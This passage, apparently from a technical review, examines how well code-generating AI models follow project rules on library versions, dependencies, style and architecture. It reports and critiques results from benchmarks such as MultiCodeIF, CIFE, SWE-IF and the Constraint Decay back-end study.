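OpenAI's o1 did best on the problem alone, with 51.2%. The standard errors are nearly 3 points, so the leading models are effectively tied.

Documentation added 6 to 10 points for these five models. The search system found only about half of the relevant documents, so a better one might have increased the gain. Error feedback added 11 to 19 points, and far more for some weaker models. GPT-4.1-nano rose from 33.8% to 67.7%, above the full GPT-4.1. The feedback came from a separate visible test, and its error messages may sometimes reveal the answer. In the seaborn example, the message includes the names of both new parameters.

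Agents similarly solved more problems when they could run their code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems as an agent with web search, and 55.3% when it could also run code.

A function can fail because it uses the wrong version's interface or because of an ordinary bug, so these scores are not compliance rates. Misra and colleagues report no run with the version left out of the prompt, so their results don't show how much the models used that information.

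Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, addressed this with newer models and a much larger set of about 124,000 test items. They tracked the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions and separated those that never changed from those that did. The models had to complete calls in real code, name functions from descriptions, and recall which parameters a function takes. They had no tools and no extra reasoning. The averages for the best model from each family, with both sizes of gap in view, are:

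| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as GPT-5.4. The gap between the two kinds of function was widest for the newest library versions. In a rerun on PyTorch, extra reasoning raised the scores but didn't stop the gap from widening.

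In the call-completion task, Cipollone and colleagues first gave models a description of the missing function, with its name removed, which raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the required version produced no further gain. They conclude that models benefit from documentation but are "version-oblivious". Both conclusions need some qualification. The description mostly specifies what the missing call should do, so its benefit is weak evidence about the value of documentation for a particular version. And in this task, functions that did not change between versions outnumber changed ones by about five to one. The version can't matter for an unchanged function, so an average over both kinds could hide a real gain on the changed ones.

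Still, the models changed their answers when given a version number. The new answers weren't correct more often, which suggests that the models lacked information about that version rather than ignored the instruction.

### Missing knowledge, habit and invention

A wrong call can result from missing knowledge, habit or invention, and the code alone often doesn't show which. In the seaborn example, GPT-4o-mini may not have learned that `bw` had been replaced, or it may have learned this and still written the familiar parameter out of habit.

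A model can lack two kinds of knowledge. It may not know which version the project uses. Stating the version number or letting an agent inspect the installed packages solves that. Or it may know the number but not what changed in that version, in which case it needs documentation. Relying on the model to look up the changes may not be enough because, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, a model that is unaware of a change has no reason to search for it. Orlanski and colleagues saw a similar problem in Luna, which searched library files for function names it already expected and so missed features it didn't remember. It's safer for the harness to supply the relevant documentation automatically.

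Habit is easier to isolate when the prompt already contains the correct interface. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models this way on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after the models' training data ended. The models were old or small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini. With only a short description of the change, 74.64% of answers used at least part of the new interface, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, the figures were 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of all answers that used the new interface and ran, roughly 32% with the short description and 62% with full documentation.

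Some failures remained even when the prompt included documentation and told the model to reason first and check the result. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called NumPy's older `unique` function even though the prompt documented the new `unique_values`. Because the prompt supplied the information, a learned preference for the older function is a likelier explanation than missing knowledge. Only 195 of 2,970 answers (6.6%) failed to adopt the change, and 56 of those used the old interface, alone or mixed with the new one. Another 781 answers adopted the change but failed to run, often because of wrong parameters or unrelated errors.

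When a model breaks a dependency rule out of habit, the best remedy is probably to check for the unwanted call by name and then have the model try again. When a function had been deprecated, Ashik and colleagues told the model to verify that the old function did not appear in its code. Together with the instruction to reason first, this raised adoption in those cases from 94.75% to 99.19%. For the other kinds of change, the extra instructions hardly affected adoption, but they helped more of the code to run. Overall, the share of code that ran rose from 66.36% to about 74%, or 7.5 percentage points. The paper gives this improvement as 11.33%, which is a relative figure.

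Running the code won't always reveal that a model has used deprecated functions, because they often still work. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored the same answers twice, once accepting deprecated functions and once rejecting them. The best of its customised models solved 31.71% of problems when deprecated functions were accepted and 26.83% when they were rejected. Projects can catch such code by treating deprecation warnings as errors.

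Another approach is to block invalid names while the model is writing, but this can make the model call the wrong function. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the example of PyTorch's `matrix_rank`, which moved to `linalg.matrix_rank`. A model that starts with the old name has already written `matrix_` when the block takes effect, so it must finish with some other valid name that begins the same way. *AdapTrack* proposes going back and starting the name again, as a programmer would.

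Invention is different again, because the package or function never existed in any version. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models in April 2026 and checked the packages they named against the public registries for Python and JavaScript:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
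| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

These rates are close to those of commercial models in 2024, which averaged 5.2%. They apply to single answers written without tools. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package will normally get an error.

Invented libraries are hard to count accurately. Churilov lowered the figures first published for these models by about a fifth, largely because they included correct import lines for packages whose import name differed from their registry name. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that 4.6% of libraries in generated code were neither on Python's registry nor part of the standard distribution. Some of those were placeholders or references to a local file, which a developer could easily fix.

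An attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malware, so checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already exist on Python's registry as low-quality squats or lookalikes. These would all pass an existence check. A list of project-approved packages would block them and also enforce a rule against new dependencies.

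## Many rule types and many models: the MultiCodeIF and CIFE benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2025 cover a much wider range of project rules than libraries and versions, and both compare more models than the two in Tang's experiment. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) introduced MultiCodeIF, which tests six models on 27 types of rule. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, December 2025) tests fourteen models on 13 categories of rule. Newer models have replaced nearly all of the models tested, so the scores matter less than the patterns, some of which reappear in later benchmarks.

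### Nine categories of rule in MultiCodeIF

MultiCodeIF has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. Duan and colleagues started from more than 1,400 snippets of open-source code. GPT-4-Turbo picked out the programming ideas in each snippet and wrote a new task around them, with one rule from a prepared list. A filter then removed near-duplicates, and people reviewed the rest. This produced 1,526 tasks with one rule each, plus 495 with two to four rules.

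Each model answered each task once. Scripts verified most of the rules that a parser can check, such as a function's return type, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the rest. The experiment did not test whether the programs worked.

| Category | Example of a rule | Main check | Average | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | Script | 73.6% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
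| Code context | Use the method in the given code | Judge | 71.3% | 78.3% | 60.0% |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | Judge | 58.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% |
| Algorithm | Use divide and conquer | Judge | 54.7% | 63.0% | 42.4% |
| Scenario | Suit a programming contest | Judge | 52.3% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Coding style | Use snake_case for variables | Script | 51.8% | 58.8% | 44.2% |
| Data structure | Use a binary search tree | Script | 49.3% | 50.3% | 41.8% |
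| Interface | Return a list | Script | 46.8% | 51.7% | 39.9% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | Judge | 33.0% | 67.0% | 2.0% |

The data structure category covers trees, stacks and the like, and no category covers software architecture. Duan and colleagues describe the averages as covering all six models, but the averages match their table only if DeepSeek-R1 is excluded. Including it changes no category's average by more than about 2.5 points.

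According to the abstract, models scored over 70% on explicit rules and under 40% on implicit or abstract ones. The table doesn't really support this. Models averaged 46.8% on interface rules, which include instructions as explicit as "return a list". They averaged 71.3% on fitting code to its surroundings, which the benchmark classes as implicit.

Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.0%, GPT-4o 62.1%, DeepSeek-V3 61.3% and DeepSeek-R1 60.4%. The two small models scored much lower, with Llama-3.2-3B at 46.8% and Qwen3-1.7B at 44.8%.

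Duan and colleagues also report a gap between closed and open models, but it is mainly a gap between large and small models. It is widest on code quality, at 52.7% against 3.5%. The 52.7% is the average of Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which is an open model, and the 3.5% is the average of the two small models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 41.0% on code quality, much closer to GPT-4o's 50.0% than to Llama's 5.0%.

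Every model was tested on every category, so the variance in the published table can be roughly divided between the two. Across the 54 scores, category accounts for about 48% of the variance, model for about 34%, and interaction and chance for the remaining 18%. Without the two small models, category's share rises to about 74% and model's falls below 4%. Choosing among the four large models in 2025 would have made little difference to overall compliance, though their code quality scores ranged from 27% to 67%.

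### Combining rules

To see what happens as rules accumulate, Duan and colleagues extended tasks one rule at a time. A task might begin by requiring a stack, then require particular operations on it, then limit how many elements it may hold. They published scores only for tasks that began with a data structure rule:

| Model | One rule | Four rules, per-rule rate | Four rules, all-rules rate |
|---|---|---|---|
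| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 42.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.3% | 43.9% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% | 39.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.8% | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.8% | 32.0% | 10.9% |

The drop from 54.5% to 18.8% reported in the abstract is GPT-4o's result on these tasks, not an average over models or categories. Much of the drop comes from counting only answers that follow every rule. The share of individual rules that GPT-4o followed fell by only 12 points, and the added rules may have been harder than the original one.

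The 18.8% figure is surprisingly high. If GPT-4o had obeyed each rule 42.4% of the time and the failures were independent, it would have obeyed all four on about 3% of tasks. The failures must have clustered, probably because the rules depend on each other. For example, a program that never creates the required stack also can't use the stack's operations.

Unrelated rules gave a different result in *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which added five rules from a set of 30 to each of 1,140 everyday Python problems and 1,055 contest problems. The rules covered style, logic, documentation, error handling and libraries. They came in random order, so later ones were not systematically harder, and scripts checked whether models followed them. On the everyday problems, Claude 4 Opus obeyed 88.8% of rules when given one at a time and 85.6% when given five together. It obeyed all five 46.8%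 of the time, almost exactly the 46.0% expected if it broke each rule independently. Adding rules therefore made each one only slightly harder to follow, but roughly halved the chance that an answer obeyed every rule it was given.

The decline can be steeper outside programming. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instructions over several turns of conversation, most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their pass rate with one.

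### Repair over several rounds

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could correct their mistakes. When an answer broke a rule, the model received its code back with the broken rule named, along with the original task, and tried again. It had up to four more attempts. The shares of tasks on which each model obeyed the rules were:

| Repair rounds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
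| None | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| One | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Two | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Three | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Four | 83.4% | 78.6% |

Claude repaired just over half of its original failures and GPT-4o a little under half, though the last round of feedback helped very little. The feedback contained hardly any new information, because the rule was already in the prompt. That suggests many of the original failures were oversights, or defaults that a reminder could overcome.

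There was no comparison group that retried without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Checking errors would also inflate the gain, because answers leave the repair loop once they pass, and a judge that sometimes passes bad code has several chances to do so.

A larger gap is that nobody checked whether the repaired programs still worked. Zhong and colleagues did test this in a related experiment, where models first wrote a program and then received the five rules one per turn, without being told of any violations. On the everyday problems, the average all-rules rate was a few points higher than when the rules came all at once. But the share of programs passing their functional tests fell by 9.3% from the level without rules, compared with 5.8% when the rules came together. Repeated editing seems to help models follow rules but also to break more programs. A later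 section covers feedback to coding agents.

### Seven rules per task in CIFE

Gunnu and colleagues took 1,000 Python tasks from four existing collections and gave each an average of seven rules. GPT-4o-mini extracted the requirements already in the request, proposed new ones, and helped people filter the list. One task asks for a small web service that manages a product inventory:

| Rule in the final version | Origin |
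|---|---|
| Use Flask | Original request |
| Use Flask-Marshmallow to convert product data | Original request |
| Handle a product id that doesn't exist | Original request |
| Return JSON from every endpoint | Added |
| Accept JSON when creating or updating a product | Added |
| Return suitable HTTP status codes | Added |
| Validate input to prevent injection attacks | Added |

GPT-4o-mini had also proposed rules requiring separate functions for each endpoint, unit tests, and comments on every function. The filter removed all three, partly because they were hard to verify in some solutions, though they are among the rules a real project would be most likely to have. Of the seven that remain, only the two about Flask are clearly project rules. Most of the others describe what the program does, as do many rules elsewhere in the benchmark, such as one to round the result to two decimal places.

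Gunnu and colleagues report three scores. Two are the per-rule compliance rate and the all-rules success rate. The third, which they call C2A, is the share of answers that obey every rule and are also completely correct. GPT-4o-mini judged both compliance and correctness by reading the code. These are the results for eight of the fourteen models:

| Model | Per-rule | All-rules | All rules and correct |
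|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B with reasoning | 84.4% | 44.9% | 20.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 82.4% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65.8% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

The abstract gives the all-rules range as 39–66%, which leaves out the best model and several of the weakest.

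The combined score distinguishes models with similar compliance rates. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B produced fully compliant answers about equally often, but the judge rated 73% of those answers completely correct for GPT-4o and only 49% for Qwen. These correctness figures call for some caution because no tests were run. The judge's compliance verdicts agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.83), but Gunnu and colleagues report no such comparison for correctness.

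They conclude that reasoning before answering improves compliance and can matter more than size. The best evidence comes from the two versions of Granite-3.3-8B, where the reasoning version's all-rules rate is 5.6 points higher. The comparison between o3-mini and GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and their quoted sizes are estimates.

### Newer models and the two spreads

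Newer benchmarks have tested more recent models, though often with coding agents instead of single prompts. In SWE-IF, which uses single prompts, Claude 4 Opus had the highest per-rule rate of 31 models on everyday problems with five rules (85.6%), followed by Grok 4 (84.8%), o4 mini (84.1%) and GPT-5 (81.8%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader in MultiCodeIF, scored 74.3%, and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 81.3%. *CodeAlignBench* (2025) shows a wider gap between the two Sonnet models (0.47 against 0.74 in one comparison), but Claude 4 Sonnet was also the judge.

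*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models build 100 software projects as agents in Claude Code. Projects took seven turns on average, with about 13 rules per turn. GLM-5.2 obeyed 80.4% of rules, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 78.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.0%, but even it obeyed every rule in only 12.7% of turns. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so the supposed advantage of closed models has not lasted, at least on this benchmark. Some of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM.

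Zhu and colleagues also compared categories of rules in the ANCHOR benchmark. Across seven models, each in two harnesses, they found average compliance of 72.4% for rules on dependencies and builds, 65.7% for code style, 56.6% for testing, 50.1% for workflow and 41.0% for reporting what the agent had done.

The ranges between the highest and lowest average per-rule rates, in percentage points, are:

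| Benchmark | Models compared | Across models | Across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCodeIF | 6 | 18 | 41 |
| CIFE | 14 | 31 | Chart only |
| SWE-IF, everyday problems | 7 leading models | 10 | 29 |
| ANCHOR | 7, each in two harnesses | 28 | 31 |
| MTAC-IFBench | 11 | 20 | Chart only |

The category range is larger than the model range wherever both are available, though only narrowly in ANCHOR. CIFE's model range is wide partly because it tested models from a 2-billion-parameter Granite to o3-mini, while SWE-IF's seven models were all among the best of their time. The harness also adds to ANCHOR's model range. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest score, 40.7%, in the OpenCode harness, but scored 51.2% in Cline.

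### Difficult rules and difficult checks

A category can score badly because models break its rules or because the check is strict, vague or wrong. Code quality in MultiCodeIF is the clearest case for concern about the check. There is no agreed standard for readable code, so the 33.0% score depends heavily on how strictly GPT-4-Turbo judged it, and a more lenient judge might have passed most of the same programs. Comparing models within the category is safer because the same judge scored them all, but that judge may still have favored polished code over code that followed the rules.

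In MultiCodeIF, the five judged categories averaged 54.0% and the four checked mostly by scripts averaged 55.4%, so judging doesn't explain the low scores in general. The gap between models varied more with the type of check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Qwen3-1.7B by 8 to 15 points in the script-checked categories and by 18 to 65 points in the judged ones. Judged rules may demand more understanding than small models have, or the judge may mark down weak code regardless of the rule. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

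Category gaps also persist when scripts do all the checking. These are SWE-IF's results for three of its leading models on everyday problems with five rules:

| Category | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error handling | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Logic | 88.7% | 93.6% | 84.4% |
| Style | 83.3% | 73.6% | 90.3% |
| Documentation | 79.4% | 68.6% | 52.3% |

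Scripts can still make one category easier to pass than another. One error-handling rule requires `OSError` instead of its older aliases. The script checks only for the aliases, so a program with no error handling passes. A documentation rule, by contrast, requires descriptions of the code in a set format, and a single formatting mistake fails the whole answer. Part of the 20-to-47-point gap between these categories therefore reflects how much a program must get right to pass. The library category also contains only two rules.

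Scripts can also be wrong. Large 2025 models broke more than a fifth of MultiCodeIF's environment rules, which is surprising because Tang's models almost always obeyed ordinary rules in small programs and SWE-IF's leading models hardly ever broke a library rule. Unusual languages like Prolog and rules about language versions may partly explain the difference. But Duan and colleagues also used Guesslang, which guesses what language code is written in, and a wrong guess could cause a compliant answer to be marked as a violation. They don't report how often their scripts or their judge agreed with human judgments.

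The agent benchmarks did make that comparison, and their results suggest that many category differences are real. In MTAC-IFBench, scripts agreed with human verdicts on 92.1% of rules and judges on 92.4%, so neither method had a clear advantage. Models followed rules about file location and encoding very well but did poorly on numerical limits, such as a cap on lines of code, even though a script can check many of those limits exactly.

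In ANCHOR, correcting the judge's errors would probably widen the gap. Zhu and colleagues found that the most common disagreement between the judge and human reviewers was over cases where an agent had done only part of what a rule required. The judge tended to pass these cases and the humans to fail them, most often on rules about testing and reporting. Reporting already had the lowest score, 41.0%, so its true compliance rate may be even lower.

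What a rule requires the model to do predicts compliance better than its category name, and the same name can cover different kinds of rules in different benchmarks. Security was among the hardest categories in CIFE but the second easiest in ANCHOR, at 68.7%. CIFE's security rules require protective code, such as masking a password as the user types it. ANCHOR has only 49 security rules, and they are often bans on dangerous commands, which an agent can obey by doing nothing unusual.

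## Architecture and database rules in web back ends

Following rules can make a program work less well. In SWE-IF, giving models five rules lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by about 6%, and the drop can be much bigger for larger programs. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente and colleagues had coding agents build complete web back ends under rules about architecture and data storage. With three such rules, the more capable agents scored an average of 30 percentage points lower on behavioural tests than with none.

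As far as the verifiers could tell, the agents mostly followed the rules even as the list grew, but the programs they delivered did not work. The title could give the impression that they forgot or ignored the rules.

### One blogging site and ten sets of rules

A back end is the part of a web application that runs on a server, answers requests and stores data. Every agent had to build the back end of the same blogging site from a specification of about 500 lines that defined the exact form of each request and reply.

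Every prompt named a web framework, a library that handles the routine work of receiving and answering requests. Dente and colleagues used four for Python (Flask, FastAPI, Django and aiohttp) and four for JavaScript (Express, Koa, Fastify and Hono). They then added as many as three more rules.

The architecture rule divides the code into four layers. When a reader posts a comment, the handler layer reads the request, the service layer checks that the article exists, and the data-access layer stores the comment. The model layer defines what a comment consists of. This separation lets a team change how requests arrive without rewriting the code that stores data.

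The database rule specifies the database engine. SQLite runs inside the program and usually keeps its data in a single file. PostgreSQL runs as a separate server that the program has to connect to with a user name and password, which the prompt supplied.

The third rule requires an object-relational mapper, SQLAlchemy for Python or Sequelize for JavaScript. This is a library that translates between database rows and objects in the program. For example, a programmer creates a comment object and saves it, and the mapper writes the query in SQL, the usual database language.

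A mapper is no use without a database, which leaves ten valid combinations for each framework and 80 tasks in all:

| Added rules | Which ones | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Framework only | 1 |
| One | Architecture, SQLite or PostgreSQL | 3 |
| Two | Architecture and a database, or a database and a mapper | 4 |
| Three | Architecture, a database and a mapper | 2 |

After each run, the researchers copied the agent's code to a clean environment, started the server, sent it a fixed series of 32 requests and checked the results with 291 assertions. An assertion might check that a reply has the right status code, or that an article counts as a favourite after a user marks it as one. The main score is the assertion pass rate, but a program that breaks any of its rules gets zero.

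Later requests depend on the accounts and articles that earlier ones created, so one early bug can cause dozens of failures. The group of requests on articles, favourites and comments contains 212 of the 291 assertions. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean half of the features work.

### How the verifiers decide

All three verifiers search the lines of code that the agent added, without running them.

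The architecture verifier first checks directory names. It accepts several names for each layer (routes, routers, handlers and views all count as the handler layer) and requires at least three of the four layers. It then checks the imports and fails the program if a lower layer imports from a higher one, such as data-access code importing a request handler. It allows imports that skip a layer on the way down, although the prompt permitted data access only through services.

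The prompt and this verifier also order the layers slightly differently. The prompt listed models above data access and required each layer to depend only on the one below. The verifier ranks data access above models, which is the more usual arrangement. An agent that followed the prompt literally and had a model import data-access code would fail.

The database verifier accepts code with at least one sign of the right engine, such as an import of its driver, and no sign of the other engine. It makes an exception for Django, whose standard settings file names SQLite, if a later line in that file switches to PostgreSQL.

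The mapper verifier is the most lenient. A program passes if it imports the mapper once or, for SQLAlchemy, if it lists the mapper as a dependency. A program could therefore import SQLAlchemy, never call it, send handwritten SQL to the database, and still pass. It could also use another mapper, because the verifier doesn't penalise that.

### Test scores under more rules

Dente and colleagues tested seven models in Mini-SWE-Agent, OpenHands or both, with three runs of each task. To save money, they ran three of the models on only 16 of the 80 tasks. These are the assertion pass rates by number of added rules:

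| Model | Harness | Tasks | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | OpenHands | 16 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | 16 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
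| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenHands | 80 | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenHands | 80 | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 29.6% | 10.7% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | OpenHands | 80 | 26.2% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Devstral-Small | Mini-SWE-Agent | 80 | 6.8% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 2.9% |

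The 30-point figure is the average drop for the first eight rows, which Dente and colleagues call the capable configurations. A configuration is a model in a particular harness. The average score for these eight fell from 78.1% with no added rules to 48.5% with three.

Few programs were completely correct. Under three rules, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands had the best score, 78.6%, but only 8.3% of its runs passed all 291 assertions.

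The true average fall is probably a little smaller than 30 points, because the 16-task subset exaggerates it. The six configurations with scores for both sets of tasks lost an average of 30.0 points on the full set and 37.8 on the subset. One likely reason is that the subset always uses PostgreSQL, while half of the three-rule tasks in the full set use SQLite, which proved easier. The correlation of 0.976 between the two sets of scores, which Dente and colleagues cite in defence of the subset, mostly reflects strong configurations doing well on both sets and is weak evidence of the size of the fall. If the subset exaggerated the fall by the same amount for the four configurations that ran only the subset, the average for all eight would be about 26 points.

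Neither harness was better for every model. Under three rules, GPT-5-mini scored 52.2% in OpenHands and 23.7% in Mini-SWE-Agent, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 27.6% in OpenHands and 46.1% in Mini-SWE-Agent. The harnesses also handled early stopping differently. Some models tended to write a closing message before finishing the work, so Dente and colleagues modified OpenHands to prompt them to continue, up to six times.

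The rules also increased token use. Excluding Devstral-Small, configurations read about two to seven times as many tokens under three rules as under none. Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent went from 1.7 million tokens per run to 7.2 million, and its score still fell by 40 points.

### The cost of each rule

Dente and colleagues calculated how much each rule lowered performance by comparing matched pairs of tasks. For PostgreSQL, one pair was Flask with the architecture rule and Flask with both the architecture rule and PostgreSQL. They averaged the differences over all such pairs and configurations.

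| Rule | Average change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 | 2.5 |
| SQLite | −14.3 | 2.5 |
| Layered architecture | −9.1 | 1.6 |
| SQLAlchemy | −1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sequelize | −0.6 | 2.2 |

The database rules reduce performance the most, but this may have little to do with following a rule about databases. Without such a rule, the prompt doesn't require a database. An agent can keep the users and articles in ordinary variables, which disappear when the server stops, and still pass, because the test requests all go to a server that has just started. A rule that names PostgreSQL therefore requires the program both to use a database and to use PostgreSQL in particular.

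Most of the drop in performance probably comes from needing a database. The two engines differ by only 5 points, which could be chance given the standard errors. A better baseline would require some database and leave the choice of engine to the agent. A real blogging site must keep its articles when the server restarts, so the extra work is realistic, but it comes more from the task than from the project's particular preferences.

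The mapper rule applies only to programs that already need a database, so its effect is that of using a mapper instead of handwritten SQL. The average effect is close to zero, but the effect on individual models can be much larger. In the 16-task subset, where the mapper is always the third rule, it lowered the scores of MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 by about 9 points but raised GPT-5.2's from 27.1% to 48.0%. Dente and colleagues suggest that the rule helped GPT-5.2 by clarifying how the program was meant to access the data. That is plausible, but each of these scores comes from only about twelve runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

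The score drops in the table seem to come mostly from one demanding requirement, the database, with less from layering and usually very little from the mapper. If so, performance depends more on which rules a project has than on how many, whereas the phrase "constraint decay" suggests that it declines as rules accumulate. MiniMax-M2.5 even scored slightly higher with the architecture rule alone than with no added rules.

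How the rules are written might also affect how much they lower agents' scores. *Constraint Decay* varied the number of rules but kept their format constant, as *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so it can't answer this question. The same paper cites a system called CodeSpec, which turns a specification into programs that check the code. On complex tasks, these executable specifications had a pass rate of 71.8%, compared with 43.8% for specifications in text. A similar approach might recover some of the points that Dente's agents lost.

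### Large differences between frameworks

The choice of framework is also a project rule, and Dente and colleagues specified a framework in every task. The averages below cover GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-235B in both harnesses and at every rule level. The last two columns show two of the six model-harness configurations.

| Framework | Average | GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent |
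|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 51.4% | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| Koa | 50.7% | 85.0% | 66.4% |
| Flask | 49.3% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| aiohttp | 38.4% | 64.3% | 48.0% |
| Fastify | 31.7% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| Django | 25.4% | 66.5% | 32.1% |
| FastAPI | 24.2% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| Hono | 18.5% | 15.9% | 54.0% |

Dente and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden conventions. Express, Koa and Flask are small and do little beyond what the programmer writes explicitly. Django finds parts of a program by their names and locations, and FastAPI uses type annotations to validate requests, so code that looks correct can fail for reasons that don't appear in it.

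This explains at most part of the table. Hono is about as small and explicit as Express, but it came last. Dente and colleagues think this is because Hono was designed for a different environment and needs an adapter to run on Node.js, the JavaScript runtime used in the study. They suggest that models may have seen few examples of that step. GPT-5-mini did very badly with FastAPI, but Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent did almost as well with it as with Koa.

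A single unfamiliar default can cause many errors. Fastify rejects POST requests with an empty body unless it is configured to accept them, and this caused half of the logic errors that MiniMax-M2.5 made in Mini-SWE-Agent. The model made only twelve runs with Fastify, and about ten of them had this error. Fastify might have ranked much higher with a model that knew about this default.

A rule can conflict with a framework's conventions as well as with the model's habits. Django comes with its own object-relational mapper, but four of the ten Django tasks required SQLAlchemy instead. An agent that follows this rule has to give up some of what Django normally provides.

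Across the 48 scores behind these averages, the configuration (model and harness) accounts for about 62% of the variance and the framework for 22%, with interaction and chance making up the rest. But Qwen3-235B did badly with every framework, and without it the framework's share rises to about 53% and the configuration's falls to 22%. MultiCodeIF showed the same pattern. However, these 48 scores measure whether the programs worked, and they would be much the same without the rule checks.

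### Following the rules and failing the tests

Dente and colleagues recalculated every score without the zeros for broken rules to see how much the verifiers affected the results. No score rose by more than 2.7 points. For the eight capable configurations, the average drop in score from no added rules to three shrank by only about one point. At most 0.7% of the programs that passed the tests under added rules failed a verifier.

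The causes of failure point the same way. GPT-5.2 sorted the failed runs of two models in Mini-SWE-Agent into categories, using the end of each agent's record, the test results and the server logs:

| Main cause | Qwen3-Coder-Next (194 of 240 runs failed) | MiniMax-M2.5 (28 of 48 runs failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Server runs but behaves wrongly | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Server does not start | 12.4% | 21.4% |
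| Program is incomplete | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Data has the wrong format | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Agent gets stuck in a loop | 3.1% | 0% |
| Program breaks a rule | 1.0% | 0% |

The 1.0% is two runs. The most common failure was a server that started normally and then gave wrong answers.

Many of those wrong answers came from the code that handles data. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, 25.5% of the logic errors were queries that ran but returned the wrong results, for instance because they combined tables incorrectly. Another 21.2% were crashes in database or mapper code. Login errors made up 22.6%, mostly because the program misread the prefix of the token that identifies a user. GPT-5.2 sorted the errors into these categories, and a human who independently labelled 50 of them agreed with it on 49.

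These results mainly measure how much worse a program works when its author has to follow the rules, and only incidentally measure disobedience. A team that interprets a 30-point loss as a sign that agents ignore its architecture would probably add more reminders, when it needs better tests of its database code.

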